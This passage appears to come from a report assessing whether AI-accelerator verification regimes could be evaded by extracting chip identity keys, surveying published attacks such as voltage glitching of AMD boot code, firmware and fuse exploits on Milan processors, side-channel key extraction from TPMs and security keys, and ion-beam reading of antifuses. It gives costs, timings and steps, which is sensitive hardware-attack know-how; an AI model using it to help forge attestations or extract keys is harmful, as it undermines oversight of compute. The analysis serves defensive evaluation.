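A regime that counts distinct chips would have to require the VCEK. AMD offers cloud providers an alternative, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, but its certificates don't contain the chip's identifier. Asad and colleagues say that some providers prefer this key because they don't want customers to be able to recognise individual chips.

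### Fault injection

The hash chain helps only if the boot code takes the version number from firmware that AMD signed. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues used fault injection to bypass this requirement.

A processor works reliably only within certain limits of voltage, clock speed, temperature and electromagnetic interference. Outside them, even for an instant, it may flip a bit or skip an instruction. This usually causes a crash, but if the processor skips the instruction that would have rejected a bad key, it carries on as though the key were good. Fault injection means causing such errors on purpose, and it can work even when the code has no bugs. It is often called glitching when the attacker does it through the power supply.

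The researchers targeted the moment when the boot code compares the hash of the public key with its stored copy. An AMD processor sets its voltage by sending commands to a regulator on the motherboard, and the researchers attached a microcontroller that could send commands to the same regulator. A very short drop in voltage sometimes made the boot code accept their public key in place of AMD's, and the processor would then accept any firmware they signed. The microcontroller cost about $30 and a device for rewriting the flash chip about $12. The attacker has to open the server and solder wires to the motherboard, but doesn't need to know how the boot code works internally.

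Each attempt took about three seconds because the processor had to restart, and even with well-chosen settings only 0.13% to 0.20% of attempts succeeded. The researchers report that success took an average of 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. Their success rates imply about 27 and 41 minutes instead, but all of these times are under an hour. Preparing the Zen 3 system took them less than four hours. The attack worked on one processor from each of the Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations, which were all the generations that supported SEV at the time.

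The versioned key on Zen 3 did not limit the damage as intended, because attackers fill in the header of their own firmware, including the SVN. The researchers set the SVN to 255, so the boot code applied $H$ zero times and returned values from the top of the chain. They used these to compute the chip's VCEK for every possible combination of versions.

The chain is weak because it depends on the firmware's version number and not on its code. AMD's signature normally guarantees that the number belongs to that code, but the glitch had bypassed the signature check. The researchers proposed deriving the key from a hash of the firmware, much as the H100 derives its Attestation Key from measurements. An attacker's firmware would then receive a key specific to its own code and could not use it to impersonate AMD's firmware.

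The attack needs physical access to one AMD processor, but not necessarily the one in the victim's server. The researchers note that an attacker could buy a CPU, extract its key, and use it against machines elsewhere. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement. As of June 2026, Asad and colleagues still list voltage glitching among the attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

Buhren, Jacob and colleagues considered on-chip sensors for sudden voltage changes a promising defence, and cited an Nvidia patent application for one, but expected some glitches to escape any particular sensor. Authenticating the commands to the regulator would not help much, because the attacker can replace the regulator. Moving the regulator onto the chip would still leave the chip open to faults caused by electromagnetic pulses. The boot code could also check each decision twice, though this would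 make it somewhat slower. Manufacturers have to build all of these defences into the silicon or the read-only memory, so none of them helps a chip already in a server.

### Old firmware and writable fuses

SEV-SNP is meant to withstand an attacker who fully controls the host's software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, by two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes how such an attacker can extract the root seed from Milan processors. The researchers tested the attack on EPYC 7413 processors in a Tyan server motherboard, installing their firmware through the board's remote-management controller without soldering anything. The attack has two stages, called MilanLaunchy and BadFuse.

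MilanLaunchy runs the attacker's code on the secure processor. AMD distributed some early Milan firmware encrypted, and its signature covered the encrypted file but not the decrypted code. Anyone who could swap the decryption key could therefore change the code without invalidating the signature. AMD had protected the key with an authentication code, but the secret used to compute it is in the boot code and is the same in every Milan chip, so someone has to extract it only once. Decrypting with the wrong key normally produces gibberish, but the researchers tried a few billion keys, which took a few minutes on average, and found one whose output began with one useful instruction, a jump to their own code.

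AMD had disclosed the underlying flaw in 2021, with few details. It couldn't change the boot code, and Milan has no way to refuse old versions of this firmware, so an owner can still reinstall a faulty version. AMD instead stopped encrypting the firmware and raised the SVN of the new releases. The researchers consider this an effective fix for MilanLaunchy alone. A machine that starts with the old firmware receives chain values for the lowest version only, like the thief who holds $s_3$, and a verifier who requires newer firmware will reject it.

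BadFuse removes that limit. After the boot code reads the root seed from the fuses, a hardware latch blocks further reading, and the researchers confirmed that the latch works. However, nothing blocks writing. The firmware includes a routine for burning fuses so that server makers can permanently tie a processor to their own motherboards, and the same routine can burn the fuses that hold secrets. The researchers found two ways to exploit this.

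One attack uses a feature that AMD had not documented. If a particular group of fuses contains the hash of a public key, the boot code trusts that key instead of AMD's. An attacker can burn in the hash of their own key, sign their own firmware with an SVN of 255, and obtain the value at the top of the chain, as in 2021 but without glitching the chip.

The other method recovers the seed by overwriting it. A fuse can go from 0 to 1 but never back, so the attacker burns one bit of the seed at a time and restarts the chip. If the VCEK changes, the bit was 0, and if it doesn't, the bit was already 1. The seed has 256 bits, so this takes 256 restarts, or about 21 hours if each restart takes five minutes. By the end, every bit of the seed in the chip is 1, so the chip can no longer derive the keys that AMD certified, and only the attacker has a copy of the original seed. An inspector who ran trustworthy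 firmware on that chip would find that its signatures matched none of its certificates. A remote verifier would see only the forged signatures, which would pass verification.

### "No action necessary"

The researchers reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD asked them to keep it secret until 24 February, then asked for an extension to 12 May because the attack also affected its Threadripper PRO workstation processors. The researchers reported BadFuse on 8 April. AMD replied on 29 April that its internal expert saw no need for action, since an attacker would first have to use MilanLaunchy, which relied on a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

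AMD is right that the two stages form a chain, but its conclusion doesn't follow. The 2021 fix left the faulty firmware usable and relied on giving patched firmware different keys. An attacker with the root seed can compute those keys too, so the fix no longer distinguishes a patched machine from an unpatched one. Asad and colleagues also describe the initial flaw as patched, which is true of the newer firmware, but the owner chooses which firmware to install.

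AMD's bulletin *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, published on 12 May 2026, describes MilanLaunchy as a "legacy attack" that the company mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on modern firmware. The bulletin does not mention BadFuse. For the affected Threadripper PRO processors, which share Milan's boot code but have no versioned key, AMD recommends controls that prevent unauthorised changes to the flash chip. This is sensible advice for an owner worried about tampering by others, but it does not help a verifier who is worried about the owner.

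AMD may not have been able to do much for Milan chips it had already sold, but it could have told customers that a valid attestation from one no longer proves which firmware the machine is running.

### Which fixes need new chips

Most of the proposed fixes would change the boot code or the fuse circuitry. The table compares them against the three ways of getting the seed: the 2021 glitch, the burned-in public key, and working out the seed bit by bit.

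| Proposed fix | What it should stop | Possible on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the custom public key feature | burned-in key | no |
| Mix the accepted public key into the seed derivation | glitch, burned-in key | no |
| Derive keys from a hash of the firmware | glitch, burned-in key | no |
| Block writing to the seed's fuses | bit-by-bit extraction | probably not |
| Enforce error correction and a checksum on the seed | bit-by-bit extraction | unclear |

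Deriving keys from a hash of the firmware is the most thorough change to the key design, but it would give every release a new key, however minor the update. A patched machine could also no longer sign as an older version while AMD prepared new certificates. The change does nothing against a thief who has the root seed, because the thief can hash a copy of the genuine firmware and derive the same key as the chip. A manufacturer that adopted this design would still have to protect the fuses.

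The researchers could not tell whether Milan's hardware lacks write protection for the seed or has it switched off by default. If it is only switched off, new firmware might be able to turn it on, but an owner could still start the machine with old firmware that leaves it off.

Milan has error correction and a checksum, but AMD left both disabled for the seed. With both enabled, the chip would refuse to start once an attacker had altered more bits than it could correct. The switches for them are also fuses, so AMD could conceivably enable them with an update. The update would have to reach each chip before the attacker did, the chip's owner, who might be the attacker, would have to cooperate, and the burned-in public key would still work.

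MilanLaunchy fails on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips because they compare the decrypted firmware with a signed hash. It also fails on Zen 1, because AMD's signature there covered the decrypted code. The researchers ran their BadFuse experiments only on Milan and claim nothing about the fuses of Zen 4 or Zen 5. The glitch experiments by Buhren, Jacob and colleagues also went no further than Zen 3. Neither group showed whether a root seed can be extracted from a newer generation.

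If the newer fuses turn out to be writable, an attacker would need another way to run code on the secure processor. Flaws that allow this still occur, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes, released in November and December 2025, for EPYC processors from the 7003 series (Milan) to the 9005 series. Such a flaw might not be enough by itself, because on Milan the SEV firmware runs with fewer privileges than the bootloader, which contains the routine that burns fuses.

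An owner may also be able to forge an attestation without the root seed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a group at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026 a software-only attack on EPYC servers that can do this. It tampers with how the chip's internal network routes memory traffic during startup. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a second attack on the same network, which diverts the secure processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The secure processor's startup checks pass, but important memory protections are never set up, which lets the attacker forge valid attestations. If these attacks work by getting a genuine chip to sign a false report, they would leave a count of distinct chips correct, as borrowing an attestation does.

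## How well do dedicated security chips keep their keys?

A secure element is a chip with its own processor and permanent memory that does little except keep secrets. It is separate from the CPU and much smaller, whereas AMD's secure processor is part of the CPU. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes secure elements as microcontrollers that generate keys, store them and sign with them, and must keep them secret even when an attacker has the chip. Bank cards, passports and high-end phones contain secure elements. So do most computers, in the form of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which holds keys and helps check the software that starts the machine.

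Manufacturers keep these chips simple because fewer functions leave less to attack and less to audit. Smartcard chips most commonly use a 40-nanometre process, many generations older than those used for modern accelerators. Infineon's SLE78, a common family in bank and identity cards, has two CPUs and a unit that encrypts the chip's memory. Secure elements typically also have a mesh of wires over the circuits to detect probing, and sensors for abnormal voltage or temperature. The sensors are meant to detect the kind of glitch that got past AMD's boot code. A security block inside a large processor shares its silicon and power supply with everything else on the die.

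A regime could store the identity key in a secure element on the accelerator's board instead of in the accelerator's own fuses. Whether this would help depends on how well secure elements protect their keys.

### Timing a signature

In 2019, 2021 and 2024, researchers published attacks that took signing keys from chips made by STMicroelectronics (ST), NXP and Infineon. In each attack, the researchers had the chip sign messages and worked out the key from measurements taken while it signed, rather than reading the key from the chip's memory. Engineers call such an unintended source of information a side channel.

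The weak point is again the fresh secret number $q$ that the chip picks for each signature. TEE.fail recovered all of it, but an attacker can manage with much less, since *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) notes that any reuse, bias or partial knowledge of this number makes the key recoverable. To see why, rearrange the signature equation:

$$q = t^{-1}(h + r d) \bmod n$$

Everything on the right is public except the private key $d$. Suppose the attacker knows that, for one signature, $q$ began with eight zero bits. Only about one in 256 of the possible values of $d$ would give such a $q$, so this signature rules out the others. The keys are 256 bits long, so in principle 32 such signatures leave only one candidate. There are far too many candidates to test one by one, but lattice reduction, a standard mathematical technique, can find the right one in seconds.

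Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues found the zeros by timing the chip's calculations (*TPM-FAIL*, 2019). A TPM made by ST worked through $q$ bit by bit and skipped any zeros at the start, so each leading zero shortened the calculation by about 200,000 ticks of the host computer's much faster clock. They controlled the host's operating system and needed no special equipment. They collected 40,000 signatures in about 80 minutes and computed the key from the 35 fastest.

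They also attacked Intel's firmware TPM, which does the same job in software on a small processor inside Intel's chipset. The firmware skipped zeros in groups of four, and the attack took less than four minutes. They also extracted a key from one over a local network in about five hours, by timing how long a server took to authenticate VPN connections.

The dedicated chip lasted about 20 times as long as the integrated one, but neither lasted long. A third TPM, made by Nuvoton, took the same time for every signature of this kind and so leaked nothing through timing. The quality of the signing code mattered more than whether the TPM was a separate chip. Intel released a firmware update in November 2019, and ST sent the researchers a new version of its chip, which resisted their attack.

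### Listening to the chip

Code that always takes the same time to run can still leak its key to someone who measures the chip directly. The currents in the chip produce a weak electromagnetic field that changes with the work the chip is doing. A coil half a millimetre wide, held over the chip and connected to an oscilloscope, can record this field.

Roche, Lomné and colleagues (2021), in *A Side Journey To Titan*, did this to the Titan Security Key, a small device that Google sells for signing in to accounts. The NXP chip inside went through the same 128 steps for every $q$, but its electromagnetic field during each step depended slightly on the bits being processed. The researchers used machine learning to identify a few bits scattered through each $q$, then recovered the key from a few thousand signatures. They needed the device for about 10 hours, equipment worth about $12,000, and acid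 to dissolve the chip's packaging while leaving the chip working.

NXP acknowledged the flaw, which also affected several other security keys and smartcards. SecurityWeek reported that Google acknowledged the research but paid no bounty because the flaw was in NXP's product. According to PortSwigger's *This NXP side-channel attack can clone Google Titan 2FA keys*, Google also said that the attack doesn't materially undermine Titan's protection against remote attackers.

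EUCLEAK, which Roche published in September 2024, is a worse attack because it needs only a few minutes with the device and the probe can stay outside the chip's packaging. It exploits a flaw in how Infineon's cryptographic library computed the inverse $q^{-1}$ in the signature formula.

The library used Euclid's algorithm, which is a series of divisions. To invert 7 modulo 31, for example, the algorithm divides 31 by 7, then 7 by the remainder 3, then 3 by the remainder 1. The whole-number results are 4, 2 and 3, and these are enough to reconstruct the starting numbers:

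$$4 + \cfrac{1}{2 + \cfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{31}{7}$$

On Infineon's chips, how long each division took depended on the numbers involved, and Roche could see each division separately in the chip's electromagnetic field. From the timings, he learned enough about the results to work out the number the chip was inverting.

To guard against this kind of attack, Infineon's library multiplied $q$ by a random number, called a mask, before inverting it, so the recording revealed only the product. But the mask was only 32 bits long, so a computer can try all of the roughly four billion possibilities.

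Roche estimates that the equipment costs about €10,000. He recorded the device he attacked, a YubiKey 5Ci login key, with an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he is confident that the cheaper oscilloscope in the €10,000 setup would have been good enough. The calculation afterwards took about 24 hours, and he thinks more engineering would bring it under one hour. The attacker has to make a new recording for each key stored in a chip.

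Roche demonstrated the full attack on the YubiKey and on a programmable smartcard from Feitian. He also found strong signs of the flaw in two newer Infineon products, one of them a TPM, and suspects it affects every Infineon security chip that uses the company's library. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this, but by July 2024 it had a fix, which makes the mask as long as $q$. Infineon offered him a patched TPM to test, but he declined because he could hardly verify the change without the source code.

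Other makers' products were affected too, including Swissbit's iShield login keys. A spokesperson for the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, told heise online that German identity documents were unaffected because they don't combine Infineon's chips with Infineon's library.

Roche still advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, because phishing is a much more likely threat than a thief extracting the key with an oscilloscope. The thief would also have to steal a password, borrow the device, and return it before the victim notices. An accelerator's owner already has the chip and would not have to do any of this.

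The same problem undermines a safeguard that login services use. The device signs a counter that goes up with every use, so the service can detect a copy when the counter stands still or goes backwards. This works because the rightful user keeps using the original. An owner who made the copy could keep the two counters in sync or stop using the original.

If an accelerator's long-term key signed rarely, an owner would find it harder to collect the thousands of signatures that TPM-FAIL and the Titan attack needed. An H100's identity key, for example, certifies another key that signs the reports. Rare signing would help less against EUCLEAK, which needs only a few recordings.

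### What the certificates tested

The ST and Infineon chips all had certificates under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, as did the NXP family that the Titan chip closely resembles. An accredited laboratory tests the product against a protection profile, a standard list of requirements for that type of product, and a public body such as the BSI issues the certificate. The profile for TPMs explicitly requires resistance to timing attacks. Eurosmart's updated profile for security chips (2026) includes an optional set of requirements for a chip that has to authenticate itself to outsiders, as an accelerator's identity chip would.

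A certificate gives an overall assurance level, such as EAL 4+, but the grade that matters most here is a component called AVA_VAN, which rates from 1 to 5 how capable an attacker the product resists. Lecture notes from TU Graz (2024) list the categories, from lowest to highest, as no rating, basic, enhanced-basic, moderate and high.

To decide which category applies, the laboratory looks for attacks that work and scores the effort each one takes. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sets out the method for the European Union's version of the scheme. The evaluators award points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it, equipment, and whether the attack needed sample chips with known secrets. They do this once for devising the attack and again for repeating it on another chip with instructions, and add the two scores. More points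 mean a harder attack. For time, the points are:

| Time needed | Points for devising the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| under a day | 1 | 3 |
| under a week | 2 | 4 |
| under a month | 3 | 6 |
| over a month | 5 | 8 |

Scoring the two phases separately makes sense. Roche's project was spread over two years, with long pauses. After he published the attack, the security company NCC Group reproduced it in two weeks in late 2024, using equipment from its own laboratory (Kondziela 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*). Someone with a finished procedure would need even less time for each additional device.

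The item about sample chips is also realistic. The Titan attack and EUCLEAK both began on programmable smartcards that ran similar signing code, where the researchers could check their guesses against keys they had chosen. A manufacturer could slow attackers down by keeping such samples of an accelerator's identity chip off the market, but that would also keep out independent researchers, who found all three of these flaws.

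Infineon's flaw survived for 14 years and about 80 evaluations, nearly all of them at the two highest AVA_VAN grades, probably in part because the evaluators had no reason to suspect it. As far as Roche knows, nobody had published a side-channel attack on this version of Euclid's algorithm. He quotes a 2020 paper that described it as safe, and LibreSSL, a well-known cryptography library, used it as a hardened alternative to another method. The mask may also have looked sufficient. Because the evaluated products contained much the same code, the evaluations also can't be counted as 80 independent attempts to break it.

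At least one hint appeared in 2019, when Moghimi and colleagues noticed that an Infineon TPM took varying times to sign. They found no relation between the signing time and the leading zeros of $q$. If the same inversion caused the variation, the mask would explain the lack of a relation, since the time would have depended on the masked number.

The testing is also short. ENISA's document suggests about three person-months for a new chip, and one to three for a product built on an already certified chip. A government that wanted to hide accelerators could spend years attacking a chip. Moghimi and colleagues recommend replacing one-off certification with evaluation that keeps up with new attacks. That seems right, though it would not have caught EUCLEAK before someone thought of that attack.

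Whether an evaluator considers an attack practical also depends on what the key is for. ENISA's document gives the example of a card whose issuer cancels its keys within days of a reported loss, which makes an attack that takes a week pointless. If a card holds a key for the whole system, even an attack that takes a year can be worthwhile. An accelerator's device key is unique to that device, but its owner will not report it stolen, so a regime should require the level of resistance needed to protect a system-wide key.

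The top grade, AVA_VAN.5, is still in use. BSI (2026) awarded it to another Infineon chip under the new European scheme. Such a certificate is good evidence that competent people tried the known attacks and failed, but much weaker evidence that the chip would resist unpublished attacks.

### A separate chip beside the accelerator

Even so, a good secure element probably protects a key better than an H100 does, because secure elements are designed in large part to resist attackers who open the package. The older manufacturing process could also be useful under an international agreement, because more countries can make or examine a 40-nanometre chip than a leading-edge one.

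A flaw in a dedicated chip should also be easier to recover from. Scrapping an accelerator because of a mistake in its signing code would be expensive, but a technician could replace a small, comparatively cheap chip on the same board. Sometimes an update is enough. After EUCLEAK, the BSI issued new certificates for three Infineon TPMs with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK: More products vulnerable to cloning attack*. YubiKeys, however, cannot take new firmware, and Roche says the library cannot be updated in the vast majority of products that contain these chips.

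The main objection is that a signature from a secure element shows only that the secure element is there. An owner could unsolder it, leave it running at the declared site, and use the accelerator somewhere else. As with a copied key, the timed pings would locate the wrong chip, but the owner would not need to extract a key. Each identity would still require one genuine secure element, so the total might be correct, but it would be a count of secure elements rather than accelerators.

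Even if both chips stay on the board, they have to communicate over wires the owner can reach. PSA Certified's (2022) catalogue of attack methods includes probing such a connection and inserting a device that alters the messages. Moghimi and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers eavesdropped on the link between a TPM and the CPU, or short-circuited the TPM's pins to corrupt its record of the software the computer had started.

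Designers could pair the two chips so that the secure element signs only after the accelerator has proved its identity over an encrypted link. But the accelerator needs its own secret to do this, and that secret has to be stored on the accelerator's large, less protected die. An owner who extracted it could imitate the accelerator and detach the secure element.

Pairing the accelerator with a secure element would still be useful. An owner who stole the accelerator's secret could misstate that one accelerator's location, but would also have to break the secure element to create extra identities. The accelerator would also have to be unable to work without the secure element; otherwise an owner could discard the secure element and have an accelerator that never answers a challenge. A tamper-evident enclosure around both chips, as in Aarne and Petrie's flexHEG design, would make separating them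 riskier, provided that someone inspects it.

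## What would it take to extract a key from a leading-edge AI accelerator?

An accelerator paired with a secure element still holds one secret on its own die, and there is little public evidence about how hard that secret would be to extract. Gu and colleagues list published attacks on Nvidia's GPUs, which exploited electromagnetic emissions, caches, weak isolation between users of one GPU, and injected code. None of the listed attacks extracted a device key, but the list is short and omits AMD's Instinct accelerators and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), so it isn't proof that nobody has done so. A government that had extracted a key would also have good reason to keep it secret.

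In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot code of an older Nvidia chip, the Tegra X1, which is the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. In a recovery mode meant for repairs, the boot code copied data in response to a USB request without properly checking the length. This let an attacker overwrite part of the chip's memory and run their own code before the chip checked any signature. Nvidia could correct the boot code only in chips it had not yet shipped.

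Nvidia's newer security code may be much better. Petrie and Aarne write that the security logic on the small control processors inside its GPUs appears to be formally verified, meaning someone has proved mathematically that it meets a specification. Such a proof could rule out a mistake like the Tegra X1's, if the specification covers it. The proof doesn't protect against a glitch that makes the chip skip an instruction, as happened with AMD's boot code, or against someone reading the fuses under a microscope.

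### Four routes to the key

The table compares the main routes. Its entries are rough judgements, because the measured cases come from other chips.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Skill | Chips destroyed | Likely traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaw | control of the server's software | very high to find the flaw, low to reuse it | none | few or none |
| Fault injection | the circuit board, sometimes the bare die; cheap equipment can be enough | high to develop, moderate to repeat | some during development | solder marks or a ground-down package |
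| Optical probing | a running chip with its back exposed; a laser microscope | specialist | some during development, perhaps more later | a disturbed cooler and thinned silicon |
| Imaging the fuses | the bare die; a focused ion beam machine | specialist | at least one per key | a missing or ruined chip |

A firmware flaw would probably be the worst for a counting regime, because an attacker who found one could use it on a whole fleet. On the H100, an attacker would probably need to run code on SEC2, the processor that can read the identity key, or take control earlier in the boot process. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state openly breaking a treaty might have thousands of experts looking for flaws, and could exploit a single flaw across all its accelerators.

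Optical probing measures signals inside a chip while it is running. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, and large processors usually sit face down in their packages, so removing the cooler exposes the back of the die. The light a transistor reflects changes slightly with its voltage, so someone who aims a laser at the right register could read a key as it passes through.

The main difficulty is resolution. Light of wavelength $\lambda$, focused inside a material of refractive index $n$, cannot separate points much closer together than

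$$d = \frac{\lambda}{2n}$$

For infrared light in silicon, $\lambda$ is about 1,100 nanometres and $n$ is about 3.5, so $d$ is roughly 160 nanometres. Transistor gates in a 5-nanometre process are about 50 nanometres apart, because the process name is mostly a label rather than a measurement. The laser spot therefore covers a few transistors at once, and the attacker has to separate their signals.

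Some newer manufacturing processes make this harder still by delivering power through wiring on the back of the die, where the metal blocks the light. An attacker can't simply strip the wiring off, because the chip needs it to run.

### Fault attacks on a hardened chip

The best recent measurements come from the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller that Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024. It has secure boot, circuits to detect glitches, and one-time-programmable memory for keys. As Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* recounts, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from that memory. Nobody managed it in the month allowed, so the company extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize. It then received four valid entries and paid the full prize for each. The security firm Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired separately, found a fifth attack.

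*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes five attacks. All five required physical access, and four used fault injection.

Aedan Cullen interrupted power to the key memory while the chip was reading its security settings. To guard against this, the chip read a known test value at about the same time and checked it. But if the power failed just after the test, the memory returned the test value again in place of the settings, and this value happened to turn debugging on.

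Marius Muench glitched the supply voltage so that the chip skipped an instruction and restarted into code he had loaded. He said the work took several months and hit many dead ends.

Kévin Courdesses avoided the glitch detectors by firing a laser pulse at the back of the die. The chip then checked the signature on a genuine program and ran a different one. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of his home-built laser equipment at under €1,000. Hextree used electromagnetic pulses, which the detectors also missed, to disturb two instructions that should have locked the memory.

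Cullen and Courdesses both had to modify the chip before attacking it. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix*, warn that these changes are irreversible and may destroy the chip. That risk matters more for an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars than for a cheap microcontroller.

Raspberry Pi's glitch detectors, which are voltage sensors of the kind proposed for AMD's processors, did only moderately well. Hextree found that even at the most sensitive setting, they missed enough voltage glitches to make an attack feasible with some effort. Raspberry Pi says it had overestimated how effective the detectors are, how hard it is to cause several faults in one attempt, and how much laser attacks cost.

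Some of the hardening has held up better. Muench and colleagues list the fault-injection flaws as fixed in later revisions of the chip. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* describes another contest, which began in July 2025 and invited side-channel attacks on the chip's hardened encryption code. After almost six months no one had won, and the company removed one of the code's defences to make the contest easier.

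### Reading the fuses directly

The remaining attack on the RP2350 has no listed fix in silicon. It reads the key memory directly, without running code or disturbing any calculation.

*Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) explains why people had thought this impractical. An ordinary fuse is a small conducting link that the manufacturer burns through, and an electron microscope easily shows the damage once the layers above are removed. The RP2350 has antifuses, which start as insulators. A high voltage punches a hole through an insulating layer that may be only about a nanometre thick, and the cell then conducts. The hole is too small for a scanning electron microscope to show.

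A sufficiently powerful microscope can show the bit stored in an antifuse memory cell, but only in a thin slice cut through the cell. One commercial laboratory quoted slightly over $3,000 per slice, so reading a 256-bit key would have cost more than half a million dollars. Suppliers advertised this type of memory as virtually impossible to read.

Zonenberg and colleagues at the security company IOActive found a way to tell which memory cells have a hole without having to see it. They stripped the chip down to the cells' metal contacts and scanned these with a focused ion beam, which deposits electric charge on whatever it hits. The charge drains away only if the cell has a hole, so the contacts show up as either bright or dark. Chipmakers already used this technique to find manufacturing defects. The contrast was strong enough for software to read the bits reliably.

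One complication is that two cells share each contact on the RP2350, so the image shows only whether at least one of them is a 1. If one cell of each pair is blank, the attacker can read the key directly. If the neighbouring cells contain random data, a dark contact still reveals that the key bit is 0, but only a quarter of contacts are dark. At a bright contact, the key bit is 1 with probability two-thirds. For a 256-bit key, the remaining uncertainty is

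$$256 \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times H\!\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 176 \text{ bits}$$

where $H(1/3) \approx 0.92$ is the uncertainty, in bits, at each bright contact. Nobody can search that many possibilities.

The owner of a product can use this to hide a key by storing the opposite of each bit in the neighbouring cell. Every contact then appears bright, so the image doesn't reveal the key. The researchers think an attacker could get around this by cutting or grounding the wires to one cell in each pair, but they haven't demonstrated it. Raspberry Pi therefore says they have "almost" shown that the memory is readable.

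### From 40 nanometres to 5

The RP2350 is made on a 40-nanometre process, while leading accelerators are made on processes of roughly 3 to 5 nanometres. IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) acknowledges that the company has not tested its method on other processes or other suppliers' antifuses. The company expects the method to work on many of them because the physics isn't specific to one chip.

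Small transistors offer less protection than process names suggest, because an antifuse cell has to withstand high programming voltages and so can't shrink as quickly as the logic around it. Programming an antifuse takes about 6 to 10.5 volts, while the transistors that do an accelerator's calculations run at around 1 volt or less. Part of the RP2350's fuse cell has a thicker insulating layer to survive the programming voltage.

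The attacker also looks at the cell's contacts, which are much larger than the hole. Contacts get smaller in newer processes, but chipmakers need to inspect them too. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the tools manufacturers use to analyse failures also help attackers, and that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper. If an accelerator has ordinary fuses instead of antifuses, the attacker may need only an electron microscope.

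Reaching the contacts would be harder on an accelerator. Newer chips have more layers of wiring, and an attacker has to remove them without damaging the cells underneath. Even on the RP2350, one early attempt with a different ion beam turned every antifuse into a 1, which erased the memory.

Advanced packaging puts the processor and its memory chips close together on a shared base, with dense connections between them. This is one reason Gu and colleagues consider physical attacks so difficult, but it matters most for fault injection and optical probing, which need a working chip. An attacker who images the fuses destroys the chip anyway and needs only the part of the die with the fuses to survive.

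Power wiring on the back of the die blocks optical probing, but it wouldn't block this attack in the same way. The attack relies on charge draining into the silicon beneath the transistors, and the manufacturing processes that put power wiring on the back remove most of that silicon. That might interfere with the attack, but whether enough charge would still drain away is an open question.

The RP2350 researchers could also buy blank chips and write their own test patterns into the memory, which let them work out where each bit was using two chips and about three days in the laboratory. An accelerator's owner would lack this advantage, because accelerators normally arrive with their identity keys already burned in. An attacker could still recognise the fuse memory by its regular structure and check a candidate private key against the public key in the chip's certificate.

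A manufacturer can also encrypt the contents of the fuses. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend putting the decryption circuit in ordinary logic, where an attacker has to find it among millions of gates. This could add a lot of work, but if every chip in a generation uses the same circuit and decryption key, the attacker has to do much of that work only once. AMD's Milan processors, for example, share a boot-code secret.

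They also recommend not storing long-lived, valuable secrets in such memory, for instance by giving each device its own key. IOActive adds that products with a different key in every device face little extra risk from its attack. That is less reassuring when keys are used to count chips, because each key represents one chip in the register and so even one is worth stealing.

### The first key and the next one

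IOActive estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to work out its attack method on blank or self-programmed RP2350s, and then one to two days to extract a key from each further chip.

An ion beam machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but an attacker can rent one. The University of Washington charged companies $200 an hour, plus $165 an hour for staff help. Eight hours with help would cost about $2,900, well under a hundredth of the old estimate for slicing through the cells of a 256-bit key. The memory has 24 sections that each take about an hour to read, so copying all of it would cost roughly $9,000.

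Neither Gu and colleagues nor Petrie and Aarne give comparable figures for accelerators. The one-off cost would almost certainly be much higher than for the RP2350, because the attacker would start without blank chips or documentation and would probably ruin several accelerators while learning. The machine time for each later chip might still cost thousands of dollars. If so, the accelerator itself would be the largest expense for each further key.

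Failed attempts would add to this. IOActive expects a real attacker to buy several samples in case one breaks, which works if they all contain the same secret. But device keys differ from chip to chip, so an attacker who ruins a chip loses its key. If half the attempts failed, the attacker would use up two accelerators on average for each key stolen.

A destroyed chip is also hard to explain to an inspector. Petrie and Aarne expect a company trying to evade domestic rules to tamper with only a few devices, which it could plausibly report as lost. This would be easier under a regime that allows unexplained losses. Extracting a key through a firmware flaw or a clean fault attack leaves the accelerator working in its rack, so an inspector might see nothing wrong.

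O'Gara and colleagues suggest that replacing accelerators frequently would limit the damage, because attackers would have to start again with each generation. They assume a lifetime of about three years, or a new generation every two. Replacement raises the total one-off cost, but a count has to include older accelerators for as long as people can use them.

### Enclosures and unclonable functions

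A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the chip with sensors and destroys secrets when they detect an intrusion. In one design, a conducting mesh runs through the walls, and cutting the mesh changes its resistance or capacitance. Another design fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect. Designers can add sensors for lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the protection running when the machine is off.

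Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to disable the accelerator as well, including a surge from a charged capacitor, many antifuses spread across the chip, and nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits. A chip can't delete a key stored in fuses, but it could make the key unreadable by burning the remaining bits to 1, provided it finished before the attacker cut the power.

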